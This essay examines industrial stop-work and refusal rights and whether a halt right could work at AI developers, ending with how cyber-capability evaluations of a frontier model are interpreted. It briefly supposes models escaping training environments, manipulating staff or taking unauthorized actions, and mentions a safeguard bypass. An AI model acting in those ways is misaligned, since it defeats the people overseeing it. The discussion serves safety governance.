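# Stop-Work Rights at AI Developers When the Hazard Is Diffuse, Delayed or Non-Physical

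## What stop-work authority is and what it assumes about danger

Stop-work authority is an employer's or regulator's rule that lets workers halt a job for everyone on it if they believe it is dangerous. It is common in oil and gas, chemicals and construction, where the person closest to a hazard often notices it first. The right to refuse is narrower. It legally protects a worker who personally declines a dangerous task, while the rest of the operation carries on. Some writers on AI governance want the people who build AI models to have a similar power, called a halt right here, which would let them stop a model's training, internal use or release.

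Industrial rules developed around fires, falls and explosions. A dangerous AI model may show no sign of danger outside a test, and may cause harm months later, in small amounts, to people who have never heard of its developer. How far stop-work authority can apply to such a model depends on what the existing rules assume about danger.

### An ordinary halt

Step Change in Safety's *SIMOPS Gas Venting* (2016), a training note for offshore crews, describes a typical case. A drilling rig stood alongside an unmanned platform. An operator vented gas to restart a well on the platform that had stopped flowing. This was a routine job that did not normally need a permit, but the vent was high up and close to the rig. The rig's manager smelled gas and told the control room. The crew immediately suspended all hot work (welding, cutting and anything else that can throw a spark) and made their systems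 safe.

That manager had the rank to give orders, but in a case from West Texas, a contractor stopped work on somebody else's site. Routh (2016) describes in *Sounding off to stop the hurt* how Anthony Gonzales and a crew of six were about to weld inside a gas plant when they smelled gas. Monitors confirmed a leak three to four feet from the spot. The plant's staff laid a wet blanket over the leak and declared the job safe. Gonzales disagreed and kept the crew off the work. A regional safety network later gave him its top prize, $1,000, for doing so.

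Most halts follow the same sequence. Someone notices a danger and stops the task without asking permission. If the task involved a flame near gas, for example, stopping it removes the flame and ends the immediate danger, even if the gas takes a while to clear. Someone then finds and repairs the fault, and work starts again. If the alarm was false, the crew has lost an hour or two.

### The right to refuse

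US federal law does not give workers in general the power to do what Gonzales did on behalf of a crew. Their protection comes from the Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970, which the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) enforces, and starts from the Act's definition of imminent danger. Section 13(a), as quoted in OSHA's *Imminent Danger*, defines this as a danger that "could reasonably be expected to cause death or serious physical harm" either immediately or before ordinary enforcement could remove it. Serious physical harm means losing all or most of the use of a part of the body. The injury from a toxic substance may come later, but the threat must still be imminent.

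Ordinary enforcement consists of a citation, a deadline for repair and a fine. National Law Review's *OSH Law Primer Part XV* (2025) describes a faster process for imminent dangers. An inspector usually arrives within a day of the complaint and asks the employer to fix the hazard or move people away from it. If the employer does nothing, the inspector posts a notice and OSHA may go to court. Only a federal judge can close the site, on a petition from the Secretary of Labor. Under OSHA's *Procedures to Counteract Imminent Dangers*, the judge may bar everyone from the place except those needed to remove the danger.

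A worker whom a foreman has just ordered onto a broken walkway cannot wait a day for an inspector. For that situation the Labor Department wrote a further rule, 29 CFR 1977.12(b)(2), which forbids employers to punish certain refusals. Garrahan (2016), in *Clarification of the Work Refusal Standard under 29 CFR 1977.12(b)(2)*, a memo to OSHA's investigators, listed the five conditions that a refusal has to meet:

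- the worker reasonably fears death or serious injury;
- the worker refuses in good faith;
- the worker has no reasonable alternative;
- there is too little time to remove the danger through regular enforcement;
- where possible, the worker has asked the employer to correct the danger and got nowhere.

Garrahan's examples show how quickly these situations arise. A pipefitter was welding inside a building when the power failed, and stopped because it was dark. OSHA staff dismissed the pipefitter's complaint, partly because the pipefitter had not called the agency first. Garrahan considered that an error because there had been no time to call. Refusals that miss one of the conditions are fairly common. In fiscal year 2014, OSHA closed 165 complaints because the refusal fell outside the rule.

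OSHA's guidance is inconsistent about how urgent the danger has to be. OSHA's *Workers' Right to Refuse Dangerous Work* requires that the worker genuinely believe an imminent danger exists, but the desk aid for investigators attached to Garrahan's memo states that the risk "need not be 'imminent.'" The regulation does not use the word, but its test includes whether there was time to bring in an inspector, which in most cases is nearly the same requirement.

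The U.S. Supreme Court upheld the rule in *Whirlpool Corp. v. Marshall* (1980). Maintenance workers at an appliance plant in Marion, Ohio, had to clear fallen objects from a wire-mesh screen about 20 feet above the floor. Several had fallen partly through it, and on June 28, 1974, one fell to his death. Two of his colleagues, Virgil Deemer and Thomas Cornwell, complained to the maintenance superintendent and then to the safety director, and Deemer contacted OSHA. The next night their foreman walked on part of the supporting frame and ordered them to do their usual work on a section of the old mesh. They refused. The company sent them away without pay for the remaining six hours of the shift and put written reprimands in their files.

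The Court unanimously sided with the Labor Department, but its opinion showed how little the rule gives workers. A worker who refuses cannot order the employer to repair anything or "clear the dangerous workplace of others". The employer does not have to pay for the lost hours under the rule, and the worker can lose the job if a court later finds the refusal unreasonable or in bad faith. The rule would not have stopped Whirlpool from sending somebody else onto the screen the same night. Regular enforcement was slow. The government had cited the company after the fatal fall and proposed a $600 penalty, but a review commission did not affirm the citation until nearly five years later, and it then allowed six more months for the repair.

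### The offshore rule

Oil and gas platforms in US federal waters are an exception, because federal regulation requires stop-work authority there. The Bureau of Safety and Environmental Enforcement (BSEE), which regulates the platforms, added the requirement in 2013 as part of tighter safety rules after the 2010 Deepwater Horizon explosion, which killed 11 people. Under the current text, 30 CFR 250.1930 in eCFR's *Safety and Environmental Management Systems (SEMS)*, every operator must give all personnel, including contractors, the authority and responsibility to stop work that creates an imminent danger, "without fear of reprisal". Anyone told to stop must do so immediately, and the person in charge of the job must ensure that the work stops in an orderly and safe way. Work resumes only when the one designated individual on the facility with "ultimate work authority" decides that the danger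 is gone, and the operator must put that decision in writing.

A contractor in the first week on a platform can halt a drilling crew but cannot restart it. BSEE defended both rules in its Federal Register notice (2013). Some commenters wanted the immediate supervisor to decide on restarts, but BSEE answered that the person responsible for the whole facility was better placed to decide. Others wanted stop-work programs to stay voluntary, and observed that in past accidents workers had hesitated to use them for fear of reprisal. BSEE drew the opposite conclusion and made the programs compulsory. Workers who have the authority may still not use it. *Safety Alert No. 229*, issued by BSEE's predecessor, the Minerals Management Service (MMS), describes a gas release that began while a crew was removing leaking valves. Investigators concluded that the crew overlooked critical warning signs, partly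 because nobody had used the company's stop-work policy.

The offshore definition of danger covers environmental harm as well as death and serious physical harm. It includes significant harm to land, air, mineral deposits, or the marine, coastal or human environment. It is also looser about time than section 13(a). The rule refers to "imminent risk or danger", but the definition of that phrase sets no time limit and includes any condition that could reasonably be expected to cause the listed harms. Several companies asked BSEE to confine the rule to dangers that were significant and out of the ordinary. BSEE declined because it thought significance was hard to quantify, and left each operator to decide which activities and risks its program should address. As written, the rule could let a worker stop a job over a slow leak into the sea. But the notice suggests that BSEE had something more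 sudden in mind, since it gave the authority to people who "witness" an activity creating a danger and limited it to the specific task or activity.

### Five assumptions about the hazard

These rules and cases assume that the hazard is visible, local, imminent and physical, and that it ends when the work stops. No regulator listed these assumptions as conditions, and none needed to, because they hold often enough on a rig or in a plant.

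"Visible" here includes anything a worker can smell, hear or read off a gas monitor. Visibility matters because it lets other people check the danger. In Texas, the monitor readings settled whether there was a leak, leaving only the blanket in dispute. The refusal rule also depends on others being able to check, because its test is what a reasonable person in the worker's place would have concluded. A judge can apply that test more easily when the danger is easy to picture, such as a sagging screen with a 20-foot drop under it.

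The danger is also close by. The source of harm, the people at risk and the worker who raises the alarm are all in one place, so the worker can see the danger well and is personally exposed to it. The refusal rule requires that exposure, protecting workers who refuse to put themselves in danger but not those who fear only for strangers. BSEE also counted danger to the public and the environment, but an offshore worker still stops a particular task on a particular facility.

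A junior worker may act alone because the danger is urgent. If there were a day to spare, an inspector could come, or a manager could weigh the evidence. The Supreme Court relied on this urgency when it distinguished the refusal rule from a bill on toxic substances that Congress had rejected, saying the rule dealt with "highly perilous and fast-moving situations".

Section 13(a) covers bodily harm, and the offshore rule adds damage to land, air and water. Neither mentions fraud, loss of privacy or harm to elections.

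Stop-work authority assumes that the hazard ends with the work, and this is the assumption to which industry most often has to make exceptions. Stopping hot work on the rig solved the problem because gas does not explode without something to ignite it. In the release that the Minerals Management Service investigated, gas kept escaping for another 32 hours after the crew evacuated, until the pipeline was nearly empty and someone could get aboard to close the valve. At chemical plants, as Perez (2026) points out in *The Law of Stop*, an abrupt shutdown can cause the release it was supposed to prevent, so trained operators have to shut the process down in order. The offshore requirement that a stop be orderly and safe reflects the same concern.

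When all five assumptions hold, a regulator can reasonably give every worker the power to stop work, because others can check the alarm within minutes, a correct halt removes the danger, and a mistaken one causes little loss. When the assumptions are weaker, so is the case for trusting any single worker's judgment, even if the possible harm is far greater.

### Stopping work on an AI model

Most of the work of making an AI model goes into a training run. Over weeks or months, large numbers of computers pass text and other data through the model and adjust its internal numbers, called weights, until it performs well. The first and largest stage is pre-training. In post-training, the developer improves the model in particular areas and adds safety features. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough computers can run the model, whatever its developer later decides.

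Staff find out what a model can do largely through evaluations, which are structured tests of its abilities and tendencies, such as whether it could guide an amateur through making a biological weapon. Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, publish safety frameworks that set out which abilities require which safeguards, or a halt. A capability threshold is the level of ability that triggers such a requirement. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) compared frameworks that set different intervals for testing. OpenAI was to test again at every doubling of "effective compute", a measure that combines computing power with improvements in method. Anthropic was to test again at every fourfold increase, and Google DeepMind at every sixfold increase.

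Hastings-Woodhouse imagines the US government taking over the development of AGI (artificial general intelligence, or AI that matches or exceeds people at every cognitive task) and running it as a single project. Any member of the technical staff, however junior, could immediately halt a training run if they suspected that continuing would create extreme and imminent risks, such as when a model tries to break out of its training environment.

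The staff member gives the instruction to pause to a designated point of contact, and nobody else has to approve it. Senior staff take turns as the contact and keep away from the model during their turn, in case it has become persuasive enough to manipulate people. Longer pauses need increasingly senior sign-off. For instance, the staff member might have to send a written justification to the project's compliance and risk teams within the hour, and if the threat looked credible, the matter would go to the board and a senior government official some hours later. Before the board decides whether to resume, the technical team must present a safety case, a structured argument from evidence that continuing would not pose intolerable risks.

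Hastings-Woodhouse models this on industrial practice, citing stop-work programs, assertiveness training for junior aircrew, and the cord that any worker on a Toyota production line can pull to stop the line. The result is much like the offshore rule, under which anyone can stop the work but only a designated authority can restart it. One difference is that the junior person's halt lapses unless someone senior soon agrees to extend it. This is partly to guard against sabotage by an insider, who could repeatedly stop the project on the pretext of safety.

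Hastings-Woodhouse considers a weaker version, in which staff submit pause requests for quick review, but doubts that it would be fast enough. Some researchers think an AI system might improve itself to far beyond human ability within hours or even minutes, which Hastings-Woodhouse calls speculative but not thoroughly rebutted. The argument for an immediate halt therefore depends on the same urgency that justifies one on a rig, and it is much weaker when an engineer expects the harm next year.

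Hastings-Woodhouse cautions that stop-work authority "is not technically enshrined in federal law" and that *Whirlpool*, the nearest precedent, would at most let individual contractors refuse to perform their own duties, not halt the project. People would also probably dispute what counts as a reasonable belief in danger in the case of AI.

The offshore rule is an exception to the remark about federal law, because it is a federal regulation that requires operators to give everyone the power to stop work. But it binds only offshore operators, so AI would need a new rule. The point about *Whirlpool* is right, and it matters more in AI than in a factory. A training run continues when an engineer refuses to supervise it, whereas a weld that a welder refuses to make has to wait until the employer finds another welder.

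### Four questions about any stop

Perez, a law professor at Bar-Ilan University, argues that talk of a "kill switch" hides most of what a working stop requires. He breaks the subject into four questions:

- What can be stopped, at what point, how fast, and with what side effects?
- Who may stop it, and against whose objection?
- What evidence is enough to justify the stop?
- Whose knowledge counts in starting, confirming or contesting it?

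His simplest example is the red button beside an escalator. The hazard is plain, pressing the button takes no expertise, and anyone present may do it. The arrangement can still fail. Early on February 27, 2026, Steven McCluskey fell at the bottom of an escalator at Davis station, near Boston, and his shirt caught in the steps and tightened around his throat. Riders passed him for more than twenty minutes before a transit employee stopped the machine. McCluskey died ten days later. Pressing the button for no reason can also injure riders.

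On a rig, a worker who smells gas often has the evidence, knows what it means, has the authority to stop the job and is standing next to it. Hastings-Woodhouse's proposal clearly states that any technical staff member may stop a training run, but it is much vaguer about evidence. Suspicion is enough for the initial halt, but the board then has to judge a safety case, and Hastings-Woodhouse concedes that nobody can yet build a full one for models significantly more advanced than those of 2025.

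In Perez's AI example, the order to stop came from outside the developer. On June 12, 2026, the US Commerce Department, citing national security, ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone, which was technically easy. The government pointed to a demonstrated way around the models' safeguards. Anthropic replied that the method was narrow and already known, that other public models could do comparable things, and that nobody had shown any harm. Perez thinks the dispute was mainly about the last of his questions, who should have the final word on whether the model was safe. Anthropic trained a filter to block the method, and access returned in stages, ending with worldwide release on July 1.

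## Hidden and slow hazards in industries that already have stop-work authority

Many industrial hazards are harder to notice than a smell of gas. A pipe can corrode for decades under its insulation, and a gauge can give a reassuring reading on a well that is about to blow out. Hazards like these have caused several disasters at companies that already had stop-work programs. Those disasters give some idea of how much stop-work authority helps when the people who hold it cannot see the danger.

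### Personal and process safety

The oil and gas industry distinguishes personal safety from process safety. Personal safety covers hazards that usually hurt one person at a time, such as falls, dropped objects and moving machinery. Process safety means keeping flammable, toxic or pressurized material contained, so it covers corrosion, pressure and misread instruments. Process accidents are much rarer, but one can kill many people and do damage well beyond the site.

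A company can be good at personal safety and bad at process safety. The third volume of *Drilling Rig Explosion and Fire at the Macondo Well* (2016), by the U.S. Chemical Safety Board, a federal agency that investigates chemical accidents but does not regulate, gives several examples. In 1989, explosions at a Phillips chemical plant killed 23 workers after several million working hours without an injury that kept anyone off normal duties. In 2004, BP's chief executive praised the company's Texas City refinery for its "best year ever" in safety because its injury rate was low. The next March, an explosion there killed 15 workers and injured 180 others. Tesoro's refinery in Anacortes, Washington, won a national safety award a few weeks before a heat exchanger burst in 2010 and killed seven people. Injury rates mostly reflect how often people slip, fall or drop things, so they are a very poor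 guide to the condition of equipment such as heat exchangers.

Programs that rely on workers to spot hazards have the same bias. Transocean, which owned the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig, required everyone on board to hand in a daily card describing something safe or unsafe they had seen. The Board noted that process hazards, and the equipment that guards against them, are "not always readily observable". The program therefore drew attention to things like missing safety glasses and poor housekeeping. Crew members told investigators that the daily quota produced pointless cards, and that they had seen people lose their jobs over what a colleague wrote.

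### Chevron Richmond, 2012

The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Chevron Richmond Refinery Pipe Rupture and Fire* (2015) describes a danger that built up over many years and became partly visible two hours before the accident.

A pipe at Chevron's refinery in Richmond, California, carried hot oil away from a distillation column. Sulfur in crude oil reacts with hot steel and gradually thins it. Carbon steel with very little silicon can thin up to 16 times faster than steel with more, and an old pipe may have sections of both. Inspectors can tell them apart only by testing every section. The section that failed was 52 inches long and had almost no silicon. For years, inspectors had measured the thickness of nearby fittings with ample silicon, and those measurements suggested that the pipe would last through 2016.

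Over the ten years before the accident, a few Chevron specialists who understood the problem repeatedly recommended either inspecting every section or replacing the pipe with a more resistant steel. In September 2009 the company's metallurgists called for full inspections of pipes like this one in a formal report. But the refinery could do major work only during planned maintenance shutdowns, and in 2007 and 2011 the group that planned them rejected requests to replace the pipe, because the work did not meet its criteria. Also in 2011, an engineer calculated a minimum safe thickness for a short stretch of pipe, but an inspector misunderstood and applied it to the whole line. The two never met to check.

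Stopping work would not have seemed natural at any point in those years. The metallurgists were warning about something that might happen years later, so they sent recommendations through the usual channels. Staff could appeal a rejection to the unit's manager, but nobody did.

On August 6, 2012, an operator found the pipe leaking. Staff soon realized they could not isolate it from the column. They reduced the flow but kept the unit running while firefighters stripped off the insulation to find the hole. Some of the firefighters thought the pipe was at about 130°F, but it was close to 640°F. Vapor escaped and briefly caught fire, but the group decided to carry on.

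The pipe burst about two hours after the discovery, and a cloud of vapor engulfed 19 employees. Eighteen got out just before it ignited, and the other, a firefighter inside a fire engine, escaped through the flames in protective clothing. Six employees had minor injuries. Smoke spread over the surrounding towns, and about 15,000 residents sought medical treatment in the following weeks. Two hours would have been long enough to shut the unit down, or at least to drain the pipe.

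Under Chevron's policy, anyone there could have stopped the work. Several people were uneasy, and some recommended a shutdown, but nobody formally used the authority. "Once I gave my opinion, I walked away," one employee told investigators, explaining that the decision belonged to the head operator. Another suspected that the leak was higher up than the others thought and proposed shutting the line down. A manager replied, "This is an emergency. We need it done right now." The employee did not press the point, saying, "I don't want to take any flack for stopping the job myself."

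The Board found that stop-work authority had worked at Richmond when someone skipped a step in a procedure, lacked protective equipment or was working in unsafe weather. It was much less useful when the problem was a leak and the remedy was to shut down a unit. The Board described it as "a decision process embedded into the chaos of the event itself", which is used only after everything else has failed. It advised companies not to "rely on Stop Work Authority as a safeguard".

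The Board had reached a similar view after a fire that killed four people at the Tosco refinery in Martinez, California, in 1999. Tosco's managers said that the workers should have used their authority to stop the job. The Board answered that planning the job properly would have been more effective. Once a job is under way, workers face more pressure to finish it, idle contractors cost money, and a worker may have to defy a supervisor's direct instructions to stop it.

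Chevron had some warning that its staff were reluctant to stop work. In a 2008 survey of 389 operators and mechanics at Richmond, 95 percent wanted to be able to stop anyone's unsafe work at any time, but only 68 percent said they would. By 2010, the share who thought stopping work could get a person into trouble had risen from 7 to 12 percent. Managers and engineers also seemed to become less willing to step in, as the share who said they would stop anyone's unsafe work fell from 77 to 64 percent. The Board called that drop statistically significant, but the 2008 survey included only 47 managers and engineers, so the drop could easily be due to chance.

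After the fire, Chevron wrote a procedure for leaks that requires inspectors, materials engineers and others to meet in a safe place and work through a checklist covering the likely cause, the temperature, the pipe's history of corrosion and whether the leak is toxic. The procedure also lists situations in which the unit must shut down, and the Board concluded that a leak like the one in 2012 would be among them. Unlike stop-work authority, the procedure brings people who understand corrosion into the decision and spares any one worker from having to insist on a shutdown.

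### The Deepwater Horizon pressure test, 2010

The Richmond workers at least knew that something was wrong. The Deepwater Horizon crew thought the well was safe after a test that should have warned them it was not.

On April 20, 2010, a drilling crew was preparing to leave the Macondo well in the Gulf of Mexico, which it had just sealed with cement. To check the seal, the crew ran a negative pressure test. In this test, a crew replaces some of the heavy drilling mud in the well with lighter seawater, so the pressure inside drops below the pressure in the surrounding rock. If the cement is sound, nothing flows in and the pressure stays low. If the pressure rises again, oil or gas is getting past the cement.

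The cement had not sealed the well, and the pressure test did not reveal the leak. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Deepwater Horizon Blowout Preventer Failure Analysis Report* lists the test as the second of four successive failures. The crew could measure pressure on the drill pipe and on a narrower line called the kill line, and the two readings differed. The Board thinks the kill line had probably been plugged by spacer, a fluid that keeps mud and seawater apart, in which case a low reading there would not have shown that the well was sealed. The Board also saw evidence of confirmation bias, the tendency to favor whatever supports an existing belief, in how the crew monitored the well.

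The crew then kept replacing mud with seawater and did not notice in time that the well was flowing. The explosion killed 11 people and seriously injured 17. According to WorkBoat's *Deepwater Horizon blowout preventer failed due to unrecognized pipe buckling, report says*, the device meant to seal the well in an emergency also failed, and oil poured into the Gulf for 87 days.

BP, which was in charge of the well, and Transocean both had stop-work programs when the Deepwater Horizon blowout happened in 2010. But a crew member who believed the well had passed its test had no reason to stop work. According to the trade magazine ISHN, the investigators concluded that the crew "did what made sense to them at the time". Executives touring the rig to help celebrate its excellent injury record also missed the danger. Transocean later called 2010 its "best year in safety" and paid its senior executives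 bonuses for it.

In the fourth volume of its Macondo report, the U.S. Chemical Safety Board criticized the offshore stop-work rule that followed the disaster, partly because it requires imminent danger. An oil well has several barriers between the oil and the crew. If one fails, the others should hold, so nobody is in immediate danger. The Board argued that even so, the "loss of a critical barrier should warrant a stop-work order."

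This would let a crew stop much earlier, while there was still time to investigate. It would have helped at Macondo only if someone had recognized that the barrier was gone, which the crew failed to do. A rule could cover that too, by treating a barrier as lost whenever its test gives conflicting results, but the Board did not propose this.

### Who may order a shutdown

Shutting down part of a refinery costs far more than stopping a weld, and operators have to do it in the right order, so a company has a good reason not to let just any employee do it.

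As Perez explains, the refinery rule California adopted after the Richmond fire requires employers to let any employee recommend a shutdown "based on a process safety hazard". Only the qualified operator in charge of the unit may order one. Elsewhere in the United States, federal rules assign emergency shutdowns to qualified operators, while a worker who notices the danger has only the right, upheld in *Whirlpool*, to refuse work.

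The U.S. Chemical Safety Board had asked California to go further and let workers and their representatives stop work they considered unsafe until the employer resolved the matter or the regulator stepped in.

California's version would probably have helped at Richmond, though perhaps only a little. Some of the workers recommended a shutdown, but the unit kept running. Under the rule, their recommendation would have had official standing, and the operator in charge would have had clear authority to act on it. That operator would still have been under pressure from managers who wanted to find the leak and keep the unit running. The rule gives the metallurgists a way to warn of a process hazard, but leaves the final decision with someone who may know much less about corrosion.

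The Board also worried that a company could blame workers after an accident for failing to stop the work, because the US offshore rule makes stopping dangerous work a responsibility as well as a right. Such blame is particularly unfair when the hazard was hidden. British and Norwegian law avoid the problem by giving elected safety representatives powers without a duty to use them, and in Norway the representatives are not liable for losses that a halt causes.

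Fear of dismissal is a more ordinary obstacle. In November 2012, an explosion killed several workers on a Gulf of Mexico platform owned by Black Elk Energy. All 24 people on board worked for contractors, and federal investigators found that fear of losing their jobs had kept them from stopping work.

Britain, Norway and Australia also involve a regulator when workers and managers disagree. In Norway, for example, a safety representative can halt work until the labor inspectorate decides whether it may continue. The Board wanted the United States to copy this because, under the offshore rule, someone chosen by the company decides on a restart. However, all three countries require the danger to be imminent or immediate, so their systems would not have helped a metallurgist worried about a pipe in 2009.

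### The Hanford vapors, 2016

In one case, workers managed to stop a job over a hazard they could not see. The Hanford site in Washington State made plutonium for US nuclear weapons, and about 56 million gallons of chemical and radioactive waste remain there in groups of underground tanks that workers call "tank farms". The Department of Energy Office of Inspector General's *Department of Energy's Actions to Address Worker Concerns Regarding Vapor Exposures* (2016) explains that heat and radiation break down chemicals in the waste and produce vapors, which workers sometimes breathe in.

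Vapors at Hanford had been a problem for at least 20 years when the dispute over them escalated in 2016. About 53 workers had medical evaluations for possible exposure in the weeks after late April, according to the trade publication ExchangeMonitor. The Hanford Atomic Metal Trades Council, which represented about 2,600 workers from 15 unions, wrote to the Department of Energy and its contractor, Washington River Protection Solutions, to demand faster action.

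On July 11 the council declared a standing stop-work order in a letter quoted in ExchangeMonitor's *Union Group Calls Halt to Hanford Tank Work Without Respirators* (2016). The order would last until everyone working inside the fence of any tank farm had to wear a supplied-air respirator, which provides clean air instead of filtering the surrounding air. The contractor had required these only around the older, single-walled tanks, where most of the incidents had happened. The council's president, Dave Molnaa, told Associated Press reporter Geranios, "I believe there is a safety risk to workers inside the tank farms".

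The council made two crews without supplied air leave the tank farms that day. By the next day the contractor had given in and was continuing the work with supplied air, ExchangeMonitor's *Two More Hanford Workers Checked for Possible Vapor Exposure* (2016) reported. The order did not protect everybody, since two workers outside the tank farms reported smelling vapors and feeling ill, according to the Associated Press' *2 More Hanford Workers Report Possible Exposure to Vapors*.

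The Washington State Office of the Attorney General announced that it had joined a union and the group Hanford Challenge in asking a federal judge to order better protection and vapor monitoring immediately. It accused the department and the contractor of cutting back on measures such as supplied air, despite knowing about the vapors for decades.

The council and the contractor settled the stop-work order on August 31, after about seven weeks. ExchangeMonitor's *Hanford Contractor, Labor Group Sign MOU on Stop Worker Order* (2016) reported that they had signed a memorandum to lift it. A later *Settlement Agreement* in the state's lawsuit notes that the memorandum covered respirators, tests of filter cartridges, and engineered controls for the vapors. The cartridge tests mattered because a filtering respirator protects the wearer only if its cartridge removes the chemicals in the air.

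This was very different from a welder putting down a torch. The council could point to dozens of medical evaluations over more than two months, rather than relying on what one worker had noticed on one day. Because it acted as an organization, no individual had to argue with a supervisor. Its order also allowed work to continue under a condition that meant workers inside the fence no longer had to breathe the vapors, which the tanks were still producing.

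The hazard was only partly hidden, though, because people could sometimes smell the vapors and some felt ill soon afterward. If the vapors had been odorless and had caused only disease many years later, the council would have had no run of incidents to cite. It would have needed air measurements and evidence of the chemicals' long-term effects on people.

### When the danger is obvious

People often fail to call a stop even when they can see the danger. A man died after his shirt caught in a Boston-area escalator in February 2026. Perez notes that two riders pulled at him briefly before moving on, but neither pressed the stop button.

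The transit authority then ran a campaign reminding riders to use the buttons. When the same escalator trapped a woman in July, it was stopped within about two minutes. This is only one incident, and the death had been widely reported, but it suggests that people may need to be told that stopping the machine is up to them. Washington's transit system once avoided publicizing its escalator buttons because it feared pranks, and put up prominent signs only after a rider was strangled.

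Trained professionals with clear instructions can do just as badly. An airliner's approach to the runway is unstable if, for example, the plane is coming in too fast or too steeply near the ground. Airlines require pilots to abandon an unstable approach, climb away and try again, which is called a go-around. Pilots have the instruments and authority to do this, but only about 3 percent of unstable approaches end in a go-around, according to Tzvetomir Blajev and William Curtis's 2017 study for the Flight Safety Foundation, cited by Perez.

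Most unstable approaches end in an uneventful landing, so pilots may learn from experience that they can get away with ignoring the rule to go around. The aviation industry has responded with automated warnings that pilots find hard to ignore. People can also learn from experience that they can get away with ignoring leaks. In April 2010 the Richmond refinery kept a unit running for two days with a leaking jet fuel pipe, despite serious objections from operators, and shut it down only when the leak got much worse.

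Workers are only somewhat better at intervening in ordinary unsafe acts. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board cites a 2010 study of 2,600 workers, mostly in oil and gas services, who intervened in only 39 percent of the unsafe acts they saw. They held back mainly because they thought the other person might get angry or defensive, and because they doubted they could stop the act.

### Whether these practices would work at an AI developer

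Hastings-Woodhouse's proposal for a halt right borrows directly from industry, and some people who worry about AI have hoped to borrow much more. In the 2022 essay *High Reliability Orgs, and AI Companies*, the LessWrong writer Raemon looked into borrowing from high-reliability organizations, which do complicated, dangerous work and very rarely have serious accidents. The original research on these organizations studied a nuclear power plant, air traffic control and a nuclear-powered aircraft carrier.

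Raemon found some of their habits worth copying, such as tracking small failures, auditing how people actually work, and resisting simple explanations. But the essay's main doubt is that AI research does not give feedback as quickly as work on an aircraft carrier, where the crew does roughly the same thing over and over and a mistake is likely to lead quickly to an accident. Raemon suspected that designing new aircraft or researching dangerous biology would be a better comparison, but had not found suitable material on either.

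These organizations also hold that the person who knows most about a problem should decide, whatever their rank. Raemon was wary of applying this principle to AI because the people best at designing models may not be the ones who think most carefully about the dangers. At Richmond, the experts were right about the danger but had too little influence. To avoid both mistakes, an AI developer has to ask which kind of expertise a decision calls for, and a safety evaluator and a model designer may answer differently.

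Much of process safety has slow feedback too, so the point about feedback is weaker than it first appears. The Richmond pipe thinned for years while the refinery ran normally, and each uneventful year made it look safer. Refineries can manage that kind of hazard by measuring pipe thickness and setting a minimum at which someone has to act. An AI developer could likewise evaluate a model at fixed points and decide beforehand which results would require a halt.

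Refinery engineers know what sulfur does to steel because other pipes have already burst, an advantage that an AI developer may lack. The American Petroleum Institute's 2009 guidance on this kind of corrosion includes a photograph of a low-silicon section of pipe that ruptured at a BP refinery. With a new AI model, the first serious accident of a given kind may be the one the developer is trying to prevent. Its staff then have to decide which results are dangerous without a record of earlier failures to compare them with.

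AI developers also differ from Richmond in who could get hurt and whether staff agree about the danger. The Richmond firefighters were standing next to the pipe, and everyone there agreed that a large fire would be a disaster. Most of the people whom a dangerous AI model could harm will never enter the developer's office, and the staff may disagree about whether a particular danger is real. Nobody at Richmond used the authority to stop, even though the danger was in front of them and they agreed it was real. It would be optimistic to expect a halt right to work better at an AI developer just because the policy lets anyone use it.

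Hospitals are the most encouraging example of these practices spreading to a new field. Raemon described a program that reported reducing serious safety events to zero over nine years, but was skeptical of the result because it depended on a vague definition of an event. Raemon later used the same figures to roughly estimate the minimum time an organization might need to become highly reliable.

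## AI hazards that appear only in test results

Engineers know roughly how thin a corroding pipe can get before it bursts, so an inspector can judge the danger by measuring its thickness. A safety evaluator at an AI developer has to infer more from a test score such as 86 out of 226: what the model can do in general, how a person or the model itself might use that ability, and how much harm would follow. A mistake at any step can lead the developer to halt work needlessly or to continue when it should stop.

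### From a score to a judgment of danger

Developers usually publish a system card with a new model, describing how they tested it and what they found. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra was the company's first model to reach the "Critical" capability threshold for cybersecurity. This means that, with the right tools and access, the model can find unknown security flaws and develop attacks on many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step.

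OpenAI reported at Astra's launch that the model scored 100 percent on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. Its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 78.5 percent. Astra's score is less impressive than it looks, because a model gets five attempts at each flaw and full marks if any of them succeeds. The flaws are also old enough that they may have appeared in its training data. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it was given, then got in by exploiting a different one from memory. OpenAI also thought the result might be inflated.

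To rule out the possibility that Astra had memorized the flaws, OpenAI built a second version of the benchmark from flaws disclosed between June and August 2026, after Astra's knowledge cutoff. Astra again did much better than Sol. The second version addressed memorization, but it still gave the models known flaws to work on, which a real attacker would have to find first.

OpenAI's security experts tested Astra on real software in a lab, supervising it for safety but giving it no hints. It broke into a widely used browser after 29 hours. The experts then discovered that they had given it a version without some of the usual protections, and Astra needed another 12 hours to adapt its attack to the official release. In a separate trial, it defeated the defenses of an operating system within 12 hours.

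This is good evidence about one browser and one operating system. Extending it to "many well-protected systems" is a matter of judgment, and an outside test gave less clear results. Irregular, a security lab, gave Astra 226 challenges involving real software and hardware. Astra solved 86 and Sol solved 34, but Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and Astra failed all seven of the hardest challenges.

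OpenAI took the more cautious view, and later evidence supports it. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, built a simulated company network without deliberately planting a way in, and the network's security had passed a design review. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra*, published on December 1, 2026, reports that both models solved it.

OpenAI planned for two possibilities. An attacker might use Astra against critical systems, or Astra might do damage itself by taking an unauthorized action. A capability score gives little idea of how likely either is. The likelihood of an attack depends partly on how well the model's safeguards hold up, and testers often switch those off to see what the model can do without them. AISI did so, and cautioned that its results do not describe the public product. Irregular estimated that each success cost about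 a third as much with Astra as with Sol, so more attackers could probably afford one. The likelihood of unauthorized action depends on what the model tends to do when left alone, which requires different tests.

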